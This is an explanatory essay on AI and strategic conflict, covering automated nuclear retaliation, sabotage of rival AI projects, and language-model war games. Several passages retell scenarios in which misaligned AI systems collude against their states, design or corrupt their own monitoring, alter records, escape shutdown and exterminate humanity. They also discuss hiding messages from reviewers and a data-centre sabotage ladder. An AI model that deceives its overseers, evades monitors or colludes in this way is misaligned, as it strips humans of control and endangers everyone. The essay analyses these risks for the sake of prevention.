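The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still contact the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

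In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch a nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against its troops. In one version, President Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, a computer would launch automatically if it detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed the threat.

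Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments:

- **800 members of the public, September 2023.** Each person read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out about 12 percentage points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 11 percent in the other group. They also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by about 13 points.
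- **About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024.** The researchers no longer told people whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.
- **117 members of Parliament, October 2024.** Each read both versions in random order. They were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, but they put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 percent in both cases.

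The politicians were more willing to give in to the automated threat even though they found it no more believable, which doesn't fit the simple theory. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure how believable the automated threat was, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters. Automation seems to give a threat some extra force, but many respondents would still have crossed the red line.

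The experiments also removed the hardest part of the problem by telling people that the machine was real and switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would be very unlikely to share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state might also claim to have a doomsday machine without building one. They think a reasonable suspicion that the machine is real could be enough to make a rival consider backing down.

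### A threat that fires by mistake

The more firmly a state binds itself to retaliate, the harder it is to stop after a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that wasn't happening. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and didn't report it to his superiors. A machine with orders to launch on that signal would have started a nuclear war.

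Even a small yearly risk of error adds up if such a machine stays on for long. With a 0.5 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 22 percent. If two rival states each have such a machine, the chance rises to about 39 percent. A state could reduce the risk by switching the machine on only during a crisis, but that is when its sensors would detect the most unusual activity. Hackers could also try to trigger a launch to start a war between their enemies.

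A superintelligence might recognise a false alarm better than Petrov did. However, a system with the judgement to stop a mistaken launch might also decide that retaliating after a real attack was pointless. If A expected this, B's threat would lose the credibility B had hoped to gain by automating it.

B could let the system decide whether an attack had happened but not how to respond. A would then try to deceive the system about the attack rather than persuade it to show mercy. The two states would also have very few real cases to train or test it on. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that no training data exist for fighting a nuclear war.

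Governments have so far promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. According to AI Frontiers, a US law for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. Schwartz and Horowitz want more nuclear states to sign a binding version of this commitment, though they think compliance might be impossible to verify.

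### Faster than anyone can intervene

Two superintelligences could also escalate a conflict without anyone ordering a launch. Suppose B's system is spying on A's military network. A's system detects the intrusion and shuts down the computers behind it, some of which also carry B's early-warning data. B's system can no longer see incoming missiles, suspects that an attack has begun and disables A's satellites. Each response is a reasonable defence against the previous move, and the exchange could take less than a minute.

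The "flash crash" of 2010 showed how quickly such reactions can spread among automated traders. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that the stock market lost around a trillion dollars within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be reversed.

Whether an exchange grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. If each response is 50 percent stronger than the last, the tenth is about 58 times as strong as the original move, but if each is 20 percent weaker, the tenth is only about a tenth as strong. Speed doesn't cause the escalation, but at one response per second, all ten happen within ten seconds, which leaves humans no chance to correct a system that responds too strongly.

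Keeping a human in the loop may not help much if the human has only seconds to decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that commanders under pressure may have to choose from a list of responses written by an algorithm. They may also trust the machine over their own judgement (automation bias).

Speed could also help keep the peace. A's system could tell B's that it had shut down the computers only to stop an intrusion, share the relevant records and restore the early-warning link, all within seconds. Human leaders in a crisis often wait hours for that kind of information. B's system would not be tired or frightened, and it could consider many innocent explanations before it responded. But the systems might not use their speed this way, and B's would still have to decide whether the records were genuine.

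A system can wait for evidence if its state's weapons will survive an attack, but if they might not, waiting could mean losing them. Secure nuclear forces therefore make fast systems safer, because a system that can still retaliate tomorrow doesn't have to decide in the next ten seconds. A later section covers how today's language models behave in simulated nuclear crises.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

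Hendrycks and colleagues apply deterrence to systems that are still being built. They argue that states will sabotage a rival's project before it produces a superintelligence that could dominate them, or that could escape its makers' control and endanger everyone. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build one. They call this stand-off *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

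B's threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because B would benefit from carrying it out. But B has to act before A's system is ready, so it must find out that the project exists. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spies could follow most AI companies' work through a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. B might still miss an advance that came from a better algorithm instead of a larger data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules.

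B must then decide which projects to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only serve consumers. They worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, their term for AI systems carrying out AI research without human help. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year. But companies can automate their research a little at a time, in the same data centres that run their commercial products. A rival therefore risks wrecking a harmless business if it acts before it has proof, and acting too late if it waits.

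The sabotage could follow an escalation ladder:

1. B spies on the developers and their equipment.
2. It secretly damages the training process, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons.
4. It bombs those data centres or power plants.
5. It attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

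On the second step, B faces a dilemma over attribution. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so B can hide its sabotage and avoid retaliation, but if A blames bad luck, it will try again. MAIM deters A only if A knows that its rivals are willing and able to sabotage its project. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want each side's readiness to be common knowledge, even if individual attacks remain secret. Even then, a third country could sabotage A's project and let B take the blame.

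To deter A, sabotage also has to work often enough that the project isn't worth its cost. Suppose the project costs 20 points and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If B has a 60 percent chance of stopping it, the project is worth 40 on average, which is more than it costs, so A goes ahead. If B gets three independent attempts, the project survives only about 6 percent of the time and A gives up. In reality, the attempts wouldn't be independent, because A would learn from each one, and A could keep copies of its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that secrecy and fortification have limits. Building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a standard one and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

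The greatest danger is that A treats the sabotage as an act of war. To limit this, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend developing better cyberweapons, so that states don't need to use bombs, and building data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree in advance on what each step of the escalation ladder means. The threat of sabotage is credible because states are assumed to believe that their survival is at stake, and they would have to keep to these limits while believing it.

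By 2026, researchers had proposed alternatives to MAIM, including the resilience and mutual restraint described in the previous section. Patell and Guest point out that experts disagree widely on how likely states are to attack a rival's AI project. They place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. If the low estimate is right, a threat to bomb data centres may not be believable, though a state might still be willing to sabotage them secretly.

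### After both systems exist

MAIM is meant to delay superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the stand-off to last for decades. If both states finish their systems, each can still threaten to sabotage the other's next big improvement. The threat could discourage either from suddenly pulling ahead, if the improvement still depends on large data centres.

The same weapons could disable systems already running, which gives each state a reason to strike first. Suppose two equally strong states are dividing 100 points, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If a surprise cyberattack shuts down the rival's system and gives the attacker a 90 percent chance of winning, attacking is worth 80 to either state, and no division can give both of them 80. If each state keeps copies of its system at many hidden sites, so that striking first gives only a 55 percent chance, attacking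 is worth 45, and both prefer an equal split.

Nuclear weapons could deter an attack on exposed data centres, but only if the attacker believed that its victim would start a nuclear war over the loss of computers, even if no one had been killed. If a government feared that its rival would doubt this threat, it could be tempted to automate its retaliation, which would risk a mistaken launch.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings against fortifying data centres, so that projects stay open to sabotage, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences. Once both systems are finished, fortification would be safer, because neither state would have to fear losing its system in a surprise attack. The states would need to change the rules just as the first system was nearing completion, when moving copies to hidden sites could look like preparation for war.

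## Would the systems do what their states want?

Most of the examples so far have treated a state and its system as one player, but the system might not do what the state wants. Even while trying to serve the state, it could start a war the state would not have wanted. It could also only pretend to serve the state and make a peace that benefits itself.

### Wars the state would not have approved

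An *unendorsed conflict* is one that the principal, on reflection, would not have approved when it deployed the system. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni define it by the time of deployment because, once a war begins, everyone with the authority to object might be dead, or might agree only because the system had distorted their judgement. If a government wanted the war all along, the conflict is endorsed, and preventing it means changing what the government wants.

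They argue that intent alignment is not sufficient to prevent unendorsed conflict, because a system can try to do what its principal wants and still fail. For intent-aligned systems to fight such a war, two things have to go wrong:

1. A system lacks some ability it needs to cooperate, or misunderstands what its principal wants from the bargaining.
2. Consulting the principal doesn't prevent the war.

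A system could lack the ability to prove a secret or make a binding promise. It could misunderstand outcomes, such as how bad a particular war would be, or how its principal would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem.

Return to the first example of uncertainty about resolve. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over 100 points, and can either demand a safe 70 or demand 90 and accept a 40 percent risk of war. If war costs A 10 points, the larger demand is worth 74 on average, so A's system makes it. But suppose the system has counted only military losses, and A's people would put the full cost at 30. War is then worth 30 to them instead of 50, and the larger demand is worth only

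0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66.

They would have wanted the safe 70. The system could have avoided the mistake by asking the government how bad the war would be.

### When asking the humans fails

An intent-aligned system should check with its principal before doing anything irreversible. This could fail in several ways:

- **There is no time.** *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that systems would act on their principals' clashing intentions far too quickly for existing human methods of resolving conflict.
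- **The overseers are absent.** An attack may have killed them or cut their lines of communication.
- **The state has given up its authority.** It may have delegated the decision completely to make a threat or promise more credible.
- **The system has changed its overseers' views.** They approve the war, but only because of the advice they have received.

Full delegation can trap a state in a war that both it and its system want to avoid. In the commitment race described earlier, a treaty gives A 50 points, a successful demand gives it 70, yielding gives it 30 and war gives it 20. A's government thinks B is 90 percent likely to yield, so it orders its system to demand 70 and gives up the power to change the order. The demand is worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65 on average, more than the 50 from a treaty. The system then discovers that B has already bound itself to the same demand. A would now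 rather yield than fight, but neither its government nor its system has the authority to change the order.

The government arguably endorsed this war if it knew that B might already be committed and accepted the risk. It did not endorse the war if it overlooked that possibility and would have written in an exception had it noticed.

Bad advice is harder to detect. Suppose A's leaders think an equal split of a disputed sea would be fair. Their system sincerely believes that A deserves two-thirds, and spends a year arguing for that share. When B refuses to give up that much, the system asks the leaders whether to fight, and they say yes, a decision that would have horrified them a year earlier. People also change their minds for good reasons, so the change alone doesn't prove that the system has misled them. Before it starts taking the system's advice, a government could at least record how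 much it would sacrifice for the sea, and later compare its decisions with that record.

According to *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction*, only a democratic process could ultimately resolve conflicts between people's intentions, because nobody would accept a ruling from a system loyal to someone else. But democratic processes are slow, so people would have to agree on the rules well before a crisis.

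### Can the research wait?

One objection to studying these problems now is that intent-aligned assistants may later be able to do the research much faster. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni largely accept this objection. They recommend giving low priority to questions that such assistants could answer and working instead on how to use the assistants safely.

However, some mistakes could happen before the assistants have done any useful research. A government or an early system might make a commitment that it can't undo, or an assistant might distort its overseers' thinking about bargaining from the start. Clifton and his co-authors therefore want to produce a manual for the people who will oversee intent-aligned systems. It might include advice to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as about distant superintelligences.

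There may also never be a trustworthy AI assistant to take over research on conflict. If AI systems become misaligned in a way that humans can't correct, early research might still prevent some of the worst outcomes. For example, developers who fail to give a system the goals they intended may still be able to avoid training it to be spiteful.

The case for postponing research is weakest on commitments, because a government can make an irreversible one in an afternoon, and research that arrives a month later would be too late to inform the decision.

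### Why developers may bargain better than their systems

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) argues that the people who build the systems may be better placed to prevent such failures than the systems themselves. He uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show that shared human values are not enough. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and both might have preferred complete surrender, but they still came close to war. Torges doubts that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to avoid it.

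Two highly intelligent systems can disagree even if neither is hiding anything. The argument that rational rivals with the same information should agree on the odds holds only if they started with the same *priors*, or beliefs before seeing any evidence. A system's priors could depend on the random numbers its developers used to start training, or on the opponents it trained against. One system might then believe its threat was credible while the other took it for a bluff.

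Ideas of fairness could differ for similar reasons. In Ultimatum game experiments that Torges cites, average offers from Western students were usually between 42 and 48 percent, but across 15 small-scale societies they ranged from 25 to 57 percent. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less with members of other cultures than with their own group, though Torges considers this evidence weak because distrust of strangers could explain it.

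If two systems have different ideas of fairness, choosing between those ideas is another bargaining problem, because each idea favours one side. Agreeing on a method for choosing would be a further bargaining problem, and Torges concludes that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". He thinks sufficiently advanced systems might arrive through reasoning at a rule both could accept, but training may not produce systems that do this.

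Developers could find it easier to agree than the superintelligences would, because they know less. In the earlier example of two fairness rules, one gives each state 50 points, while the other gives 67 to the state that can use the whole prize and 33 to its rival. Two superintelligences would know which state was which, so each could insist on the rule that favoured its own side. If developers working years earlier think the two states are equally likely to be in the better position, both rules are worth 50 points to them on average. They then have no reason to fight over the choice and a strong reason to agree, since a clash would leave both states with nothing.

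Torges adds that people tend to fear losses and care less than they should about the size of a very large prize. Both biases would make human negotiators more willing to settle.

The developers could build a single system from the start, which would remove the need for bargaining between systems. But Torges expects competing national projects to be much more reluctant to join forces than private companies would be. The developers could also build separate systems that are compatible with each other. They might agree on a common procedure for high-stakes negotiations, or give the people who train the systems the same instructions about which bargaining behaviour to approve. Such an agreement would be largely self-enforcing, like a rule about which side of the road to drive on.

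Even making the systems compatible may be hard in a close race, because each developer may have made its choices before seeing the other's. In Torges's simple model, agreement is almost guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead and the other adapts to it. His argument also requires governments to know less than they do. They can already count each other's data centres and guess who will be stronger, which gives them grounds for disagreement.

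### The secret bargain in *AI 2027*

The danger from an unfaithful system is different, because it might be very good at avoiding war. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, two misaligned systems keep the peace and divide the world between themselves. The American system, Agent-5, belongs to a fictional company called OpenBrain. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, belongs to a fictional company called DeepCent. An earlier American system designed Agent-5 to protect its own interests instead of OpenBrain's, and by 2028 officials almost always accept Agent-5's advice. The bargain then unfolds in three stages:

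1. **The alliance.** DeepCent-2 is much less capable than Agent-5 but recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself. The two have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans.
2. **The arms build-up.** Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is developing terrifying weapons, and offers to design better ones. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Military leaders stop objecting to taking humans out of the loop, and new factories are soon making a million robots a month.
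3. **The peace.** In 2029, the two heavily armed states agree to stop. Their systems propose replacing themselves with Consensus-1, which will supposedly want both countries to flourish. International monitors oversee the replacement, but Consensus-1 really serves a mixture of the two old systems' goals. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The build-up makes both states want a treaty, and it provides the factories and robots that Consensus-1 later controls. The two systems also reach the kind of bargain that rivals should reach under Fearon's theory, but the states and their people are among the things the systems divide.

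Kokotajlo and colleagues compare guessing what such systems would do to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. They explored many other branches of their story and say they are not particularly attached to this one. The story shows in detail how a collusive peace could happen, but it is not evidence that such a peace is likely.

### What changes if one system is loyal?

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, adds an American system that is faithful to its state. The story begins with an unfaithful one, Agent-4, which expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. DeepCent asks its own misaligned system, Deep-1, to study the copy, and the two systems secretly join forces. Each would betray the other if it could, but in place of a binding promise, they become so dependent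 on each other that neither can seize power alone.

The United States shuts Agent-4 down, but Agent-4 has already escaped and later publishes its own weights. More than a dozen governments start using it because they don't want to depend on American AI. Agent-4 and Deep-2, an improved version of Deep-1, gain control of weapons in several countries and encourage hostility towards the United States. They still estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, the loyal American system. Humans would keep the Earth. Deep-2 would get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

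Elara-3 accepts, although its side would probably win a war. It cares about the people who would die, and, like the humans it represents, it prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble on everything. Suppose the United States values all of space at 100 points and a quarter of it at 85. It has a 90 percent chance of winning a war, but would lose 10 points by fighting. War is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 points, which is less than the 85 points for a quarter of space.

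Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host states about a public arms control treaty but not about the division of space. China's leaders later lose power to a US-led world government, and realise too late that Deep-2 had betrayed them. So if only one state has a loyal system, the other can lose everything in a settlement that both systems recommend.

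Kokotajlo finds the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a third world war. The scenario's main author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The final version resembles one of the endings of *AI 2027*, from which he took the idea of Consensus-1, and he wonders whether the resemblance reflects reality or a lack of imagination. It is therefore weak evidence that real systems would make such a deal.

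### Would misaligned rivals side with each other?

Misaligned systems are no more loyal to each other than to humans, but *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that trying to play them off against each other would fail because they could communicate with each other much better than with people.

The post compares humans to a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to exploit the rivalry between two colonial powers. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and they understand each other's hints. Between meetings with the tribe, one power uses the tribe's offer as a threat in its negotiations with the other. The other power then makes a better offer, and the two powers divide the land.

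Superintelligences might have a further advantage over humans if they had solved the alignment problem for themselves, because they could check that a jointly built successor would serve them both. Humans who had not solved it couldn't check whether the successor would serve them too, so they couldn't safely join the agreement. The systems would have no reason to help them join, because the humans would want a share.

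A commenter objects that misaligned systems are natural rivals. Systems partly aligned with humanity would have something in common and could form a coalition around it. The misaligned systems might then unite against them, as the Axis powers united in the Second World War, but the commenter expects that the Axis would have broken down if it had won.

The colonial comparison is also less one-sided than the post suggests. Britain and France fought each other in North America in the eighteenth century, each with indigenous allies. Indigenous peoples still lost most of their land, but the alliances show that powerful rivals don't always unite against weaker parties. A state would also start with advantages the tribe lacked, since it owns the computers and can threaten to switch them off.

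How badly a system's loyalty has failed may matter a great deal. If two systems care somewhat about their states' populations and somewhat about other goals, both still have a reason to avoid a peace that ends in mass death, which they would lack if they cared nothing for people.

The nearly 700 agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI models, so they are weak evidence about how rival superintelligences would behave. Agents from one developer have similar training and may be copies of the same model, so they can easily predict each other. The agents in the break-in also had no conflict between states to settle. To work together, an American and a Chinese system would have to overcome different training and goals, and find a way to communicate without either government noticing.

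### A bargain between unequals

A blogger who writes as Gatlen thinks the alliance in *AI 2027* is implausible because Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 would struggle to tell whether Agent-5 had secretly designed their successor to serve only Agent-5. Combining their goals might also be extremely difficult, because a model's values are not stored in a separate part that engineers can copy. Gatlen estimates a roughly 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. In that time, human overseers might become suspicious or someone might build a stronger system.

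Gatlen imagines that a fight would destroy both systems half the time, leave Agent-5 in control 40 percent of the time and leave DeepCent-2 in control 10 percent of the time. Agent-5 could then offer DeepCent-2 up to 60 percent of the future and still do as well as by fighting. If DeepCent-2 would get nothing from a dishonest offer, it should accept 60 percent whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the offer is honest. But a dishonest Agent-5 could promise 60 percent as easily as 20, so a generous offer isn't evidence that Agent-5 is honest.

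The systems might prefer a lottery that deletes Agent-5 with a 20 percent chance and DeepCent-2 with an 80 percent chance. Each would then be twice as likely to take control as in a fight. Gatlen points out that someone would still have to make sure the loser was deleted, which is the same problem Powell found in lotteries between states.

Gatlen makes clear that these percentages are intuitions. Gatlen sees a strong incentive to bargain, because even the weaker system could do great harm, for example by persuading China to bomb American data centres. The doubts are mainly about whether the systems could carry out and enforce the deal.

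If those doubts are justified, they also count against honest treaties that rely on a joint successor. A collusive successor would be even harder to build, because the systems would have to hide their work from both governments. But some kinds of collusion need no successor and little agreement. Two misaligned systems could each urge their own state to build more weapons and give the system more control, because each would benefit.

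### What could a state check?

Suppose A's system recommends a treaty and explains why it is good for A. A loyal system would do this if the treaty were good, but so would a system that was colluding with B's system. Before the recommendation, A thought there was a 20 percent chance that its system was colluding. If colluding systems would recommend such a treaty 90 percent of the time and loyal ones 60 percent of the time, the recommendation should raise A's estimate to about 27 percent. B's system will probably support the treaty too, but that shouldn't reassure A if the two systems are working together.

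An independent reviewer would help more. If the reviewer would approve 90 percent of good treaties and only 30 percent of collusive ones, its approval would lower A's estimate of the probability that the treaty is collusive from 27 to about 11 percent. But it is difficult to find a reviewer that is capable enough to understand the treaty and has not joined the conspiracy.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses older systems to monitor Agent-5. Some are too weak to keep up, the strongest is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring itself. A state could avoid the last mistake by not letting its AI adviser help design the checks on that adviser. It could also treat "this is too complicated for humans to understand" as a reason to reject a treaty, since Agent-5's predecessor gives this excuse when humans question its research.

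The scenario with several competing systems contains a more promising check. The American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to examine each other, and within a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken humans months to devise. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and it casts doubt on Elara-3 by pointing to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. In China, researchers ask Deep-1 to help them interpret the published results, and it steers them towards doubting the American verdict. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the same evidence therefore leads to different decisions in the two countries, partly because of who explains it.

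The two governments could also compare what their systems have told them. In that scenario, the White House knows about the division of space and China's leaders don't. A direct conversation between the leaders could have exposed Deep-2, but the White House would have had to give up a secret that worked in its favour, and Deep-2 would probably have called the warning an American trick.

States could choose terms that people can check without a superintelligence. Before Consensus-1 is ready, inspectors in the scenario make sure that about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power is switched off and that the high-speed cables between the remaining chips are cut. These measures do serious economic damage, but human inspectors can see whether they have been carried out. Monitors who watch engineers install a joint successor can confirm that the replacement is taking place, but they can't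 check its goals.

A government might also forbid its system to talk privately with the rival's. Humans could then read every message, though a superintelligence might hide information in small choices of wording. Review would slow down two loyal systems trying to stop an accidental war. If reviewers needed an hour for each message, an exchange of ten messages would take ten hours. The states could allow a fast channel for explaining incidents and sharing warning data, and require human approval for any agreement that transfers weapons, computers or authority.

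## What do experiments with today's AI models show?

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear states and recorded their decisions, since nobody can stage a crisis between two superintelligences. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best known of these war games, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

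Every turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its rival's credibility.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It gave a *signal*, a statement of what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne scored each action from −95 to 1,000 to measure escalation, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game.

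| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched its signals | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
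| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of the games and that both sides signalled a readiness to use nuclear weapons in 95 percent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeated the figure for use, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the figure for threats. But Payne counts every action with a score of 450 or more as tactical use, and two of those actions are only threats of a larger strike. Some of the games counted as tactical use may therefore have involved no nuclear strike.

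### Bluffs, threats and deadlines

At low levels, where little was at stake, 84 percent of Claude's actions matched what it had announced. At higher levels, it did more than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. GPT-5.2 more often did less than it had announced, while Gemini did more about as often as it did less.

It is unclear how much these false signals could deceive anyone. According to the paper's description of the rules, a model saw its rival's signal only after the turn, next to the action the rival had taken. If so, a false signal could affect the sender's reputation but could not mislead the other model about that turn's move. Another passage, however, describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn.

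Rivals usually didn't back down after a threat. The models issued 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, so the overall figure mostly reflects how rivals responded to GPT-5.2. Rivals de-escalated after 25 percent of nuclear-level actions of any kind. Payne doesn't report how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so it's hard to tell whether the threats had any effect.

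GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate much further when games had deadlines. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In a typical game without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most extreme action scored 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In a typical game with a deadline, its most extreme action scored 900, near the top of the scale.

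In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were a bluff. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. A simulated accident then turned the strikes into an attack on cities.

The number of games is small, but the pattern is probably not pure chance. GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with a deadline. If the wins had fallen at random, that would happen only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadline games also had more alarming stories. In one, both models were told in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

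### How much did the rules cause?

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Payne finds this somewhat alarming and suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

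The rules of the games may offer a simpler explanation. A model that made a concession while its rival stood firm lost territory, and the two couldn't end the game by signing an agreement to divide the territory. Whoever finished ahead won, so each player had reason to care only about its lead, like a system with an α of 1 in the earlier model of relative gains. The games can't show whether the models would have found a deal that both preferred to war, because the rules left almost no room for one.

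Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. His main evidence is the three games in which a model played itself:

- Two copies of Claude found each other credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7.
- Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.
- Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear level on turn 1.

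Only the Claude game supports the claim, and the GPT-5.2 game contradicts it. A more convincing finding is that it matters what a state is credible about. Schelling was interested in credible threats, but GPT-5.2's rivals expected it to show restraint and took advantage of that.

Accidents in the simulation could only make a model's action more escalatory. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post about the study, points out that they caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action both times, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The post calculates from Payne's charts that even the most aggressive model chose actions at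 or above the level of tactical nuclear use at most 11 percent of the time.

No model told its rival that an escalation had been an accident, although the prompts suggested that it consider doing so, and the rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. This weakens the hope that fast systems would clear up misunderstandings within seconds. But the game rewarded escalation, so a model had little reason to say that an escalation was unintended.

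The models also played assigned characters. One leader was cautious, intellectual and worried about his image, and the other was unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Payne argues that these roles don't explain the results, because each model played both leaders and kept its own style. But he also presents Gemini's remarks about the value of being unpredictable as a sign of its strategic personality, even though the second leader's briefing already called him unpredictable. According to a footnote, one of the remarks Payne attributes to Gemini came from Claude, playing that leader.

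Payne says 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with confidence. The paper had also not been peer reviewed when it became news, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

A small experiment suggests that escalation depends more on the objective an AI is given than on the model. League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) describes a war game between two nuclear states with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

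League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who also wrote about Payne's study for War on the Rocks, blame the training data, because they think models have read far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about de-escalation. If League and Dawson are right, however, their last version is the most relevant to state-loyal systems, because a state would normally give its system an objective.

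### From the first war games to the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Researchers had seen models escalate before. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

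The tendency may partly predate language models. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) mentions a 2021 finding that war games with heavy computer automation more often led to nuclear use.

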